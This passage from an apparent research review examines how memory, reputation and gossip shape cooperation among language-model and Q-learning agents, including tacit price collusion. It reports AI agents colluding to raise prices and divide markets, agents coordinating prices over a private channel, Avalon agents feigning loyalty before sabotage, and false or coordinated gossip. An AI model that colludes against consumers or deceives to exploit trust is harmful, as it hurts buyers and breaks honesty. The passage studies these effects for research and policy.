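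In these models, every agent applies a fixed rule. A language model may apply no consistent rule, or it may understand a situation that a simple score would misrepresent. Only experiments can show which is more common.

### Six language models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition and reputation using six models released before 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open-weight Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points.

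The models played the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report and three other games. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second, who decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

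Under repetition, the same players met every round and saw their last three rounds together. Under reputation, players got new partners every round and saw a record of each partner's past games. The simple version of this record showed the outcomes of the partner's own games over the last three rounds. The richer version added the earlier games of the partner's opponents, of those opponents' opponents, and so on within the same three rounds. The researchers told the models there was an 80% chance of another round. They actually ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight, to match a discount factor (δ) of 0.8.

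They also tried mediators, to which players can hand over their decision, and contracts, which attach payments to particular moves. Neither depends on memory. Except in the reputation games, every combination of models played each game three times. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all. The next table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

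| Arrangement | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Simple reputation | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Richer reputation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

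Memory clearly helped. Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Repetition raised the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.59, with the smallest gains in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In a three-player public goods game, a player can't withhold its contribution from a free-rider without also hurting the third player.

Reputation helped less, and in the traveller's dilemma it made no clear difference. More information about partners led to less cooperation, the opposite of what the leading eight norms would suggest.

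### What happens when better-paid models spread

The average of 0.59 is for a population in which all six models are equally common. In practice, users might switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, in which a model's share of the population grows if it earns more than average against the current mix and shrinks if it earns less. They started with equal shares and ran 1,000 steps.

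When games were repeated, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 as weaker models were eliminated. In the public goods game alone, it rose from 0.33 to 0.99. Models that reciprocate earn a full payoff with each other, while models that defect needlessly or reciprocate badly earn less. As these weaker models disappear, the rest meet cooperative partners more often. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the same process lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02 because it eliminated the models that still cooperated sometimes.

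This is some of the best evidence that memory produces cooperation. Competitive pressure, which is often expected to produce selfish behaviour, favoured cooperation here once agents could remember their partners. However, the simulation was limited to six existing models, so no one could introduce an agent built to exploit the winners. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with purpose-built agents to future work.

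The simulation could not cover reputation because it needs a payoff for each combination of models, and under reputation an agent's payoff depends on a series of changing partners. The fair comparison is therefore between the figures before any selection, which are 0.59 for repetition and 0.32 for simple reputation.

### Why reputation fell behind

Tewolde and colleagues proved that richer reputation, like repetition, can sustain full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Their proof uses a norm like the leading eight, in which players keep a good label if they refuse to cooperate with a partner labelled bad. Players need the complete history to work out these labels, because whether a refusal was fair can depend on events going back to the first round. The models in the experiment saw only three rounds of history. For records that short, and for simple reputation of any length, the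 researchers proved only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

Universal defection is still an equilibrium under both mechanisms, so the proof does not mean that models are equally likely to cooperate under each.

In practice, models outside the Gemini family defected in 50% to 100% of first moves in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma under reputation, which gave many players a bad record from the start. The models also defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Some models started badly under repetition too, but two fixed partners can recover by watching each other's next moves. Under reputation, a player that tries to start cooperating meets a new partner each time, and that partner may also have a bad record.

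The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. A second language model classified the reasons the models gave. Under reputation, it found mentions of uncertainty about other players in 58% of decisions and no appeals to reciprocity, although some models appealed to reciprocity under repetition.

The richer record may simply have been hard to use. The models received it as a nested list of games and had to work out who had punished whom and why. Shortening the record from three rounds to two raised the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that the models had trouble with the amount of information.

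### Gossip in the donation game

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got much better results by letting agents judge each other in words. Nine agents played a donation game in which helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. One pair met in each of 36 rounds, and each agent was the donor about four times. No pair met twice, so direct reciprocity was impossible. After each meeting, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. All agents could read every earlier message but knew nothing else about meetings they had not taken part in.

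The researchers ran the game with eight models, using the same model for all nine agents in each run. They told the agents in one condition that the game would go on indefinitely, and in another that it would end after round 36. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
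| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Averaged over the eight models, gossip raised cooperation from about 6% to 86%. But when the agents knew which round would be the last, six of the eight models cooperated 2% of the time or less, even though they could still gossip (last column). Those models apparently helped because they expected a good reputation to benefit them later, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated in both cases, so its behaviour probably comes more from habits learned in training.

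The prompts described the agents as rational and far-sighted, and some also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues found that this explanation helped some weaker models but was not the main cause of cooperation.

Gossip can be false. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected. In another, Qwen3-235B publicly accused a donor of defecting when the donor had helped it. The system tolerated some false gossip because agents could compare the messages with their own experience. In another test, the researchers added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers.

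However, the recipient has no strong reason to be honest, because in the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues describe, an agent's payoff does not depend on what it writes about others. The strategy in their proof also shares a flaw with image scoring. Donors refuse anyone whom others have reported for defecting, and recipients report every refusal. A donor that refuses a defector would therefore get a bad report itself and would do better to help. Agents could avoid this by ignoring reports of justified refusals, as under the leading eight.

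Words let an agent explain this kind of thing, and they seem to matter. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Even with this convention, several models did worse than with full messages.

### Choosing partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini can avoid partners they distrust. After each encounter, an agent writes short assessments of its partner and itself, each with a score from −1 to 1. It can also gossip about the partner, and it decides whether to keep a link for future interactions.

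The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments that a trustee could share as promised or keep. Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times and measured cooperation over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
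| Without reputation, with gossip | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the benefit came from the agents' own assessments. Removing gossip made little difference, perhaps because about 90% of it in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so agents got little warning about cheats from it. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, gossip mattered far more because an agent had no other way to learn about a new partner.

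In RepuNet, the same agents can meet again, so some of the cooperation may come from direct reciprocity. Agents can also punish a cheat by cutting links with it. Because they don't have to defect against the cheat, their own records show no refusal to cooperate that others could misread. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with good reputations formed clusters and left defectors isolated.

The starting conditions also favoured cooperation. Ren and colleagues gave some of RepuNet's agents a preference for the common good, which Zhu and colleagues criticise. Tewolde and colleagues instead told all of their agents to maximise their own points. Cooperation in RepuNet was low without reputation, so these preferences were not enough by themselves, but they may have helped the reputation system increase cooperation.

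### Reputation in a game of deception

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied reputation in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. One of the good players, Merlin, knows from the start who the evil players are. A leader proposes a team for each mission and everyone votes on it. Evil players on an approved team can secretly sabotage the mission. The good side wins if three of the five missions succeed, unless an evil player then correctly guesses who Merlin is.

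All the players ran on GPT-5.1. After each game, the program revealed the roles and every agent wrote notes about itself and the others. Each agent started the next game with its last three self-assessments and all its earlier observations about each player. The study covered 188 games, including a series of 50 with the same five names.

The agents used these notes in their discussions, referring to past games 105 times when arguing for a decision in the 50-game series. Ellawela ranked the players by how many positive words the others had written about them by game 20. In the remaining games, the top two players received 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 received by the bottom two. Excluding the times leaders chose themselves reduced the difference to 38%.

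A reputation can thus affect whom agents choose to work with, but it is less clear that it should have here. The program assigned roles at random in every game, so a player's past loyalty was no evidence of which side it was on now. The five players were also copies of one model. They may have developed different styles through their notes, but Alice's good reputation could equally have come from drawing good roles early on. One agent saw the problem and warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

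In their notes, agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. But they wrote the notes after learning his role, so the difference may reflect hindsight rather than an ability to detect deception.

The experiment also shows how an agent can exploit trust. An evil player can let the first missions succeed so that it looks loyal, then sabotage a later one. Evil players did this in 9 of 12 games when the model had a medium or high reasoning budget. With a low budget, they did it in none of the 6 comparable games and in 36% of the other five-player games. The samples are small, but the results suggest that more capable agents may be better at building a good reputation in order to exploit it.

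### What the agents could see

The four studies gave agents very different information about their partners.

| Study | What an agent saw about its partner | Who produced the information | Choice of partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reputation, Tewolde and colleagues | Outcomes of the partner's games in the last 3 rounds | Automatic record | No |
| Richer reputation, Tewolde and colleagues | The same, plus earlier games of the partner's opponents | Automatic record | No |
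| Zhu and colleagues | Every public message since the start | Earlier recipients, who could lie | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Its own latest assessment, updated by gossip | The agent itself and others | Yes |
| Ellawela | Its own notes from all earlier games | The agent itself, after learning the roles | Yes, when leading |

The most accurate records produced the least cooperation, possibly because an automatic record only lists moves and leaves the agent to judge them, while gossip and written assessments already include a judgement. An agent that reads "repeated defection" in a message does not need to work out what happened in the partner's past games. Messages that everyone can read also give agents a shared opinion of a partner, which reduces the disagreements that arise when each agent judges privately.

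The payoffs differed too. In the donation game of Zhu and colleagues, help is worth five times what it costs, so cooperation needs a δ of only 0.2, and the agents had 0.99. The prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues needs a δ of 0.5, and the agents had 0.8. With this smaller margin, mistakes and doubts about the partner can more easily undermine cooperation. Zhu and colleagues also tried a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, keeping the benefit at 5 and the cost at 1. Average cooperation with gossip fell from 86% in the donation game to about 65%, and LLaMA 4 Maverick's rate fell from 94% to 17%.

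Mixing models probably also made cooperation harder. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models together, and some of them reciprocated poorly. In the other three studies, all the agents in a game except the attackers ran on the same model, so they were likely to interpret a message or a refusal in similar ways. An open market would be more like the mixed population that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

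No one has yet varied these factors separately. The results support the claim that reputation can make language models cooperate with strangers, but they do not show that publishing a record of past moves is enough. The evidence for direct reciprocity is stronger, because repetition led to cooperation with mixed models and modest payoffs.

### New names

In all of these experiments, each agent kept its name, but real agents may be able to change theirs. Suppose that agents in the data exchange trust newcomers fully and can change their names freely. An agent can then defect in every round under a new name and earn 3 each time, while an honest agent earns 2.

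Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). One solution is a period of "dues", in which a newcomer cooperates while its established partner defects. In the data exchange, the newcomer earns 0 instead of 2 in a round of dues. An agent that cheats and changes its name therefore gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, a loss worth 1.6 today when δ is 0.8. One round of dues is enough to deter this if δ is at least 0.5.

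These dues apply to honest newcomers too, because nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat. The pair also produces a total of 3 in that round instead of 4. This loss is the social cost in the paper's title, and it grows with the number of new agents that join.

An entry fee removes the need to treat newcomers badly. At a δ of 0.8, a fee of 1.25 per name would cancel the gain from cheating once. But it would also keep out honest agents that expect to earn too little to cover it. Friedman and Resnick also discuss free names that each participant can obtain only once. For AI agents, someone would have to decide who counts as a participant: the program, the company that runs it, or the person it acts for.

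### Copies and replacements

Identity is harder to pin down for software because one operator can run copies of the same agent under many names. The copies can then recommend one another. Zhu and colleagues introduced attackers that did this with only two agents, and an open registry might contain thousands. Copying also limits what victims can learn, because an agent that has learned to avoid one name will still trust the same program under another.

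The opposite problem arises when an operator changes the agent but keeps its name. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games that Tewolde and colleagues tested, while GPT-5.2 almost always defected. If an operator replaced one model with the other, the agent would keep its record, but the record would no longer predict its behaviour. Changing the agent's instructions alone could have a similar effect.

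Reputation can still work if the operator expects to keep using the name. A company that replaces its agent with a less cooperative one will lose business once its partners notice, just as a shop loses customers if it hires rude staff. The record then describes the operator's conduct, which gives the operator a reason to supervise its agents. This incentive is weaker if the operator can sell the name, as the owner of an ERC-8004 identity can.

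## The view that memory lets pricing agents collude

Sellers that remember each other's prices can also reciprocate, at their customers' expense. The programs in Axelrod's tournaments followed rules that people had written, but a pricing program could learn to reciprocate without anyone intending it. A competition authority would then find no messages between the rivals.

The case that sellers have learned to reciprocate is strong if a seller that cuts its price ends up worse off because its rivals react, and if prices fall once the sellers can't remember. High prices alone do not prove it. Calvano and colleagues tested both the response to price cuts and the effect of removing memory in the 2020 experiment that began the modern debate.

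### Two algorithms in one market

The experiment puts two Q-learning algorithms in the two-seller version of the pricing game, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Each algorithm chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It starts with no information about demand or its rival, and it discounts future profit with a δ of 0.95.

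The algorithm's explicit memory covers one round. The two prices from that round can form 225 pairs, and for each pair the algorithm keeps 15 estimates, one for every price it could charge next, for a total of 3,375. In each round it looks up the estimates for the last pair of prices and usually charges the price with the highest one. It then updates only the estimate for the price it charged, using the Q-learning rule with a learning rate of 0.15 in the main setting.

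Sometimes the algorithm picks a price at random instead, because otherwise it might never learn what an unpromising price would earn. Every choice is random at the start, and the share of random choices then falls steadily, to about 14% after 500,000 rounds and 2% after a million. A session ends when neither algorithm's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

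A rival's reaction affects the estimates in the algorithm's table. Suppose, for example, that both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round. Holding that price forever earns 0.323 a round, which is worth 6.46 in total at a δ of 0.95. The best one-round cut, to about 1.60, earns 0.355. If both sellers then drop to 1.54 for a round before returning to 1.78, each earns only 0.250 in that round. The cell for cutting therefore settles near 6.42, slightly below the estimate for holding, and the algorithm stops cutting without having any concept of punishment.

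### What the algorithms learned

In the main setting, the sellers reached an average collusion index (Δ) of 0.85. The result was similar across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and how quickly random choices became less frequent, with Δ ranging from 0.70 to 0.90.

The form of collusion varied between sessions. Both sellers settled on constant prices in 64% of sessions, but the two prices were identical in only 28%. In the other 36% of sessions, prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually between two pairs of prices.

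The high prices were also close to the best each seller could do. For each session, Calvano and colleagues calculated the most profitable response to the strategy the rival had learned. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing this best response, so the outcome was a Nash equilibrium. On average, a seller missed 0.2% of its possible profit. The strategies were further from optimal in situations the sellers rarely met, and they almost never formed a subgame perfect equilibrium, but the average loss in those situations was below 2%.

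### The forced price cut

The most important test came after the strategies had settled. The researchers forced one algorithm to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. They then let both algorithms follow their learned strategies.

The rival cut its price in the next round. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it fell about 13%, to 1.54, more or less regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then rose gradually and usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The price war made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the discounted profit of the agent that cut first by 3% to 4% on average.

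The low prices that followed a forced cut seem to have been a punishment rather than a drift back to a resting point. When the cheater regained control of its price, it charged about as little as its rival did in that round. A seller that only reacted to its rival would have had no reason to do so, because the rival had just charged the high price. But the cheater's memory also included its own cut, and it had learned what usually followed one. After a small forced cut, both sellers also went below the level of the cut before they recovered, which fits a punishment but not a drift back.

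A seller that remembers only one round can carry out a punishment that lasts six, because the previous round's prices show how far the punishment has gone. A pair of very low prices leads to a slightly higher pair, which leads to a higher one again. Barlo and colleagues used the same method in their proof for players with one-round memory, but nobody designed it into these sellers. In 92% of sessions, the sellers returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 possible pairs.

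The algorithms never learned grim trigger, which punishes any defection permanently. While they were still trying random prices, each constantly defected by accident, and a permanent punishment would have trapped them both. Learning in this noisy setting therefore favoured forgiving strategies.

### More sellers and harder conditions

Collusion weakened but did not disappear when Calvano and colleagues made the market less favourable to it.

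| Market | Collusion index (Δ) |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's unit cost | 0.76 |
| Two sellers, small random changes in demand | 0.80 |
| Two sellers, larger random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

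The figures for three and four sellers are striking because older laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers, but rarely among three and almost never among four. Some recent experiments with people have found more collusion.

Δ probably falls as sellers join because learning gets harder. Each additional seller multiplies the number of price combinations by 15, so the table grows from 3,375 estimates with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. When the researchers gave three sellers more time to experiment and a lower learning rate, Δ rose from 0.64 to almost 0.75. Incentives do not explain the fall, because four sellers can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.56, and these algorithms had a δ of 0.95.

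Random entry did the most damage. Punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

### Taking the memory away

An algorithm without memory has a single row of 15 estimates, one for each price, so it can't react to a rival's price cut. Calvano and colleagues found that these algorithms set almost competitive prices. The algorithms' small extra profit was only a little more than expected, given that the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available.

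Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reported results for three lengths of memory in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a 2019 working paper that preceded the published study. The products in the working paper differed more from each other, so its figures are not directly comparable with those above.

| Rounds of prices remembered | Collusion index (Δ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
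| 2 | 0.76 |

Almost all of memory's effect on collusion comes from the first round remembered, as the theory predicts. Adding a second round slightly reduces collusion. Calvano and colleagues suggest that this is because remembering two rounds makes the table as large as having four sellers would, and a larger table takes more experience to fill.

Making the sellers impatient had a similar effect to removing their memory. In the published study, Δ fell from over 0.80 to 0.16 as δ fell to 0.35, just below the 0.39 that two sellers need to sustain the monopoly price with grim trigger. Δ then rose slightly at even lower values of δ, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. Critics see such effects as a sign that more of the high prices may come from faulty learning rather than punishment.

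The experiment's practical weakness is that the pricing agents learned slowly. With middling settings, a session took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about eight years if sellers change their prices every five minutes. Profits began to rise well before that, and a company could train its software in a simulation first, but for some years the slow learning was a good reason to doubt that the result mattered outside the laboratory.

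### Language models need far less time

A language model does not have to start from random prices. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 pricing agents compete in a two-seller market for only 300 rounds. Each agent knew its unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy. It did not know the demand curve and was not told that its competitor was also a program. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or retaliation.

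Besides the rolling 100-round record of prices and profits, each agent had two text files, one for plans and one for insights. It rewrote both every round and lost anything it did not copy into the new version.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions that differed in only a few lines, with 21 runs of each. The first version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second reminded the agent that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and invited it to try risky or aggressive options to gather data.

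Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first. They sometimes exceeded even the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly profit. Under the second version, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the average profit corresponds to a Δ of about 0.55. The wording changed what the agents focused on. The reminder about lower prices gave them no new information, since all 20 new agents with each version said yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor sells more.

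A business can therefore raise its customers' prices with a harmless-looking sentence in its pricing agent's instructions, but it may not want to keep that sentence. When two sellers used different versions of the instructions, both still priced above the competitive level, but the seller with the more aggressive version charged less and earned more.

The researchers also tried telling agents that profit now is better than profit later. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the researchers did not tell the agents how much better early profit is, and even fairly impatient sellers can sustain the monopoly price in this market. Unexpectedly, the instruction also led agents to mention price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often.

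When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, the average price was 1.79 and profits gave a Δ of about 0.43. This is well below GPT-4's result with the same instructions, but still far above the competitive level. The researchers also found the pattern in repeated auctions. Two GPT-4 agents often bid well below what the item was worth to them when their instructions stressed that lower winning bids mean higher profits, but bid close to the full value when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often.

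### Thoughts about price wars

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues used software to sort the agents' plans. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans from the main experiment, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of these 221 sentences came from agents given the version of the instructions that led to higher prices.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether such thoughts affected prices. They returned to a point early in a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with one of three sentences about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. They then asked for a price and compared it with the agent's original price. They did this with each sentence for both agents in 12 rounds of each of 42 runs, making 3,024 comparisons.

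| Inserted plan | Change in price, all runs | First version of instructions | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The average rise of 0.039 is about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, a fair amount for one sentence in one round. Erasing the insights can't explain the rise, because the researchers also erased them when they inserted plans to undercut, and prices then fell. Each kind of sentence had more effect on the agents whose instructions favored the opposite behavior, which suggests that the other agents were already inclined to act on it.

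This is direct evidence that the content of an agent's memory can keep prices up. An agent that writes "avoid price wars" in its file has a reason not to cut prices in every later round, as long as it keeps the line. It doesn't need to have experienced a price war, because GPT-4 could have learned to avoid them from business texts in its training data.

There is less evidence that the agents punished each other. Fish and colleagues measured how closely each seller's price followed its rival's price from the previous round. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the seller's next price was only about 0.01 lower under the first version of the instructions and 0.002 lower under the second. Because sellers adjusted slowly, a response lasted several rounds, but it remained small. The average response would cancel only about a third of what a seller gains by undercutting the monopoly price for one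 round.

The Q-learners in the forced-cut test reacted much more strongly than the language models did. The two measurements differ somewhat because Fish and colleagues looked at ordinary price movements, and an agent might respond differently to a large, obvious cut. Still, on current evidence, the language models seem to have avoided cutting prices more because they expected a price war than because they had experienced one.

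### Dividing a market without a word

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing markets between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied two firms that could both produce two goods, A and B. The firms chose quantities, and the price of each good fell as their total output of it rose. In the main setting, the first firm could make A for 40 and B for 50 per unit, and the second firm's costs were the reverse. Each agent saw its results from the last 15 rounds and kept files of plans and insights, like the agents in Fish and colleagues' study. The agents didn't know that the game would last 50 rounds.

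If the firms compete, both sell both goods at a price of 63.33, and each earns 1,444 per round. If each firm instead sells only the good it makes more cheaply, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, and consumer surplus was 27% lower than under competition.

A firm in a divided market always has a reason to re-enter the other firm's market. Selling 20 units of the other firm's good would raise its profit from 1,800 to 2,000 for one round. If this led to a return to full competition, it would earn 356 less in every later round than it did under the division. Under grim trigger, the division is stable if the firms' discount factor is at least 0.36, so even moderately patient firms would keep to it.

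Lin and colleagues report that the agents stayed out of markets they had left, and argue that the agents understood the threat of retaliation. The notes give this some support, since one GPT-4.1 agent reminded itself to watch for the competitor's return or sudden retaliation. But not every agent regarded the division as settled, because one Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent concluded in its notes that it should go back into a market it had left.

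Part of the result has a simpler explanation. With these costs, each firm would specialise to some extent even under competition, because it earns more on the good it makes cheaply. The instructions also told the agents that producing little or none of a product might be justified, especially if its cost was high, and an agent could follow this advice without thinking about its rival.

The researchers dealt with the first problem by making the costs nearly equal (49 and 50), and a GPT-4.1 pair still divided the market. They also tested all six models with equal costs. Many could divide markets, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers. The study shows that language models can divide a market in a way that hurts consumers without communicating with each other. It provides less evidence about whether memory of the rival sustains the division.

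### Instructions as a form of memory

Pricing agents usually start a new market with empty notes but keep their instructions, so a developer who improves those instructions after each trial carries experience from one market into the next. Developers increasingly have another language model make these improvements. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when they do this for pricing agents.

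Two sellers running on GPT-5.2 competed in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. They could see the full price history of the current market and their own earlier reasoning. Afterwards, a second model read each seller's record and revised a page of general advice that both sellers would receive next time. After three cycles, the advice had been revised 24 times. Tian barred the advice from containing specific prices or serving as a channel for secret messages.

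The first cycle produced advice to think about price relative to the competitor's rather than in absolute terms. The second added that a seller should "ratchet" its price upward when competitors' prices drift up, keeping a stable discount. The third advised sellers to avoid identical prices, avoid being the most expensive, and stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results.

With this advice, the sellers' prices became steadier and they shared profits more evenly. Tian measured how far each seller's profit was from its share under monopoly, and the distance was significantly smaller after the third cycle than at the start (p = 0.03). Total profit did not change significantly. Sellers without the advice already priced above the competitive level, so the advice made existing collusion more stable.

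The effect carried over to four markets with different demand that had played no part in the revisions. In contrast, when Calvano and colleagues paired trained Q-learning algorithms with unfamiliar partners, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 before it recovered, because each algorithm had adapted to one particular rival. Advice in plain language is more general because it contains only the lessons a model drew from records of who did what, not the records themselves.

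The set-up gave the sellers an advantage that real competitors should not have, because the second model saw both sellers' private records and gave both the same advice, aimed at raising their combined profit. Two companies that each refined their own instructions might not end up with rules that fit together so well. The published excerpts describe a way for sellers to follow each other's prices, but contain no threat to punish a rival. Following prices helps sellers coordinate, but doesn't by itself make undercutting unprofitable.

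### Private messages and public listings

In a market with two sellers, each has only one rival to watch. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger pricing game, with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit.

In some runs the agents had a private channel, and they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices. Competition law has always dealt with explicit collusion of this kind.

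Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. A board like this can help even a large group spot price cuts, because it shows every seller's price separately.

Anthropic treats the matching prices as collusion, but they don't prove it, because sellers with the same costs and similar products would also charge about the same under competition. Proof would require knowing how far the common price was above the competitive one, and the published account gives no figures for prices or profits. It also offers another explanation: copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic also describes, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which left them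 all worse off. A market with several different models might behave differently.

### Which experiments varied memory

All of these sellers could use information about the past, but few of the experiments changed that information while leaving everything else alone.

| Study | What the sellers could use | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Last round's prices and learned estimates | Length of price memory (0, 1 or 2 rounds) |
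| Fish and colleagues | 100 rounds of prices, plans and insights | Content of the plans; existence of the notes only with a single seller |
| Tian | Full price history, notes and refined advice | The advice drawn from earlier markets |
| Lin and colleagues | 15 rounds of results, plans and insights | Nothing about memory |
| Anthropic | Public listings, and messages in some runs | The private channel, not memory |

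Only the Q-learning experiments removed the sellers' memory of each other, and collusion largely disappeared when they did. For language models, the best evidence is the test with inserted plans, which shows that what an agent remembers affects its price, but not that agents with no memory would compete.

Fish and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent as the only seller in a market. In some runs, they erased its notes after every round but left the price history in place. The agent settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 when they were erased. It had no rival to reward or punish, so the notes must have helped in some other way, most likely by letting the agent keep track of which prices it had tried and what it had learned from them.

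If researchers erased two competing agents' notes and the agents' prices changed, the reason could be that the agents had forgotten each other's conduct or that they had become worse at finding a profitable price. A cleaner test would tell both agents exactly how demand works, so that they had nothing to learn about customers, and vary only the record of each other's prices.

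## The view that long memory destroys cooperation between language models

Liu and colleagues ran much the same test in social dilemmas, changing only how many past rounds each agent could see. The agents knew every payoff, so they had nothing to learn about the game itself. Agents with long records often cooperated far less than agents that saw only the last round or two. If agents cooperate because they can reward and punish each other, a longer record should help them cooperate, or at least do no harm.

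### Records of 0 to 80 rounds

The seven models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B. Anyone can download their weights, and the last number in each name is a measure of size in billions of parameters. Copies of the same model played each other in the four games that Tewolde and colleagues used: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game.

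Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the researchers told the agents in the prompt that there was always a 99% chance of another round. Before each choice, an agent saw everyone's moves and its own payoff for the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose. The researchers ran each setting three times.

With a δ of 0.99, cooperation is easy to sustain in theory. Grim trigger needs a δ of only 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.63 in the trust game. The table shows how often the agents cooperated, averaged over the seven models.

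| Rounds visible | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 14% | 31% | 4% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 73% | 63% | 51% | 72% |
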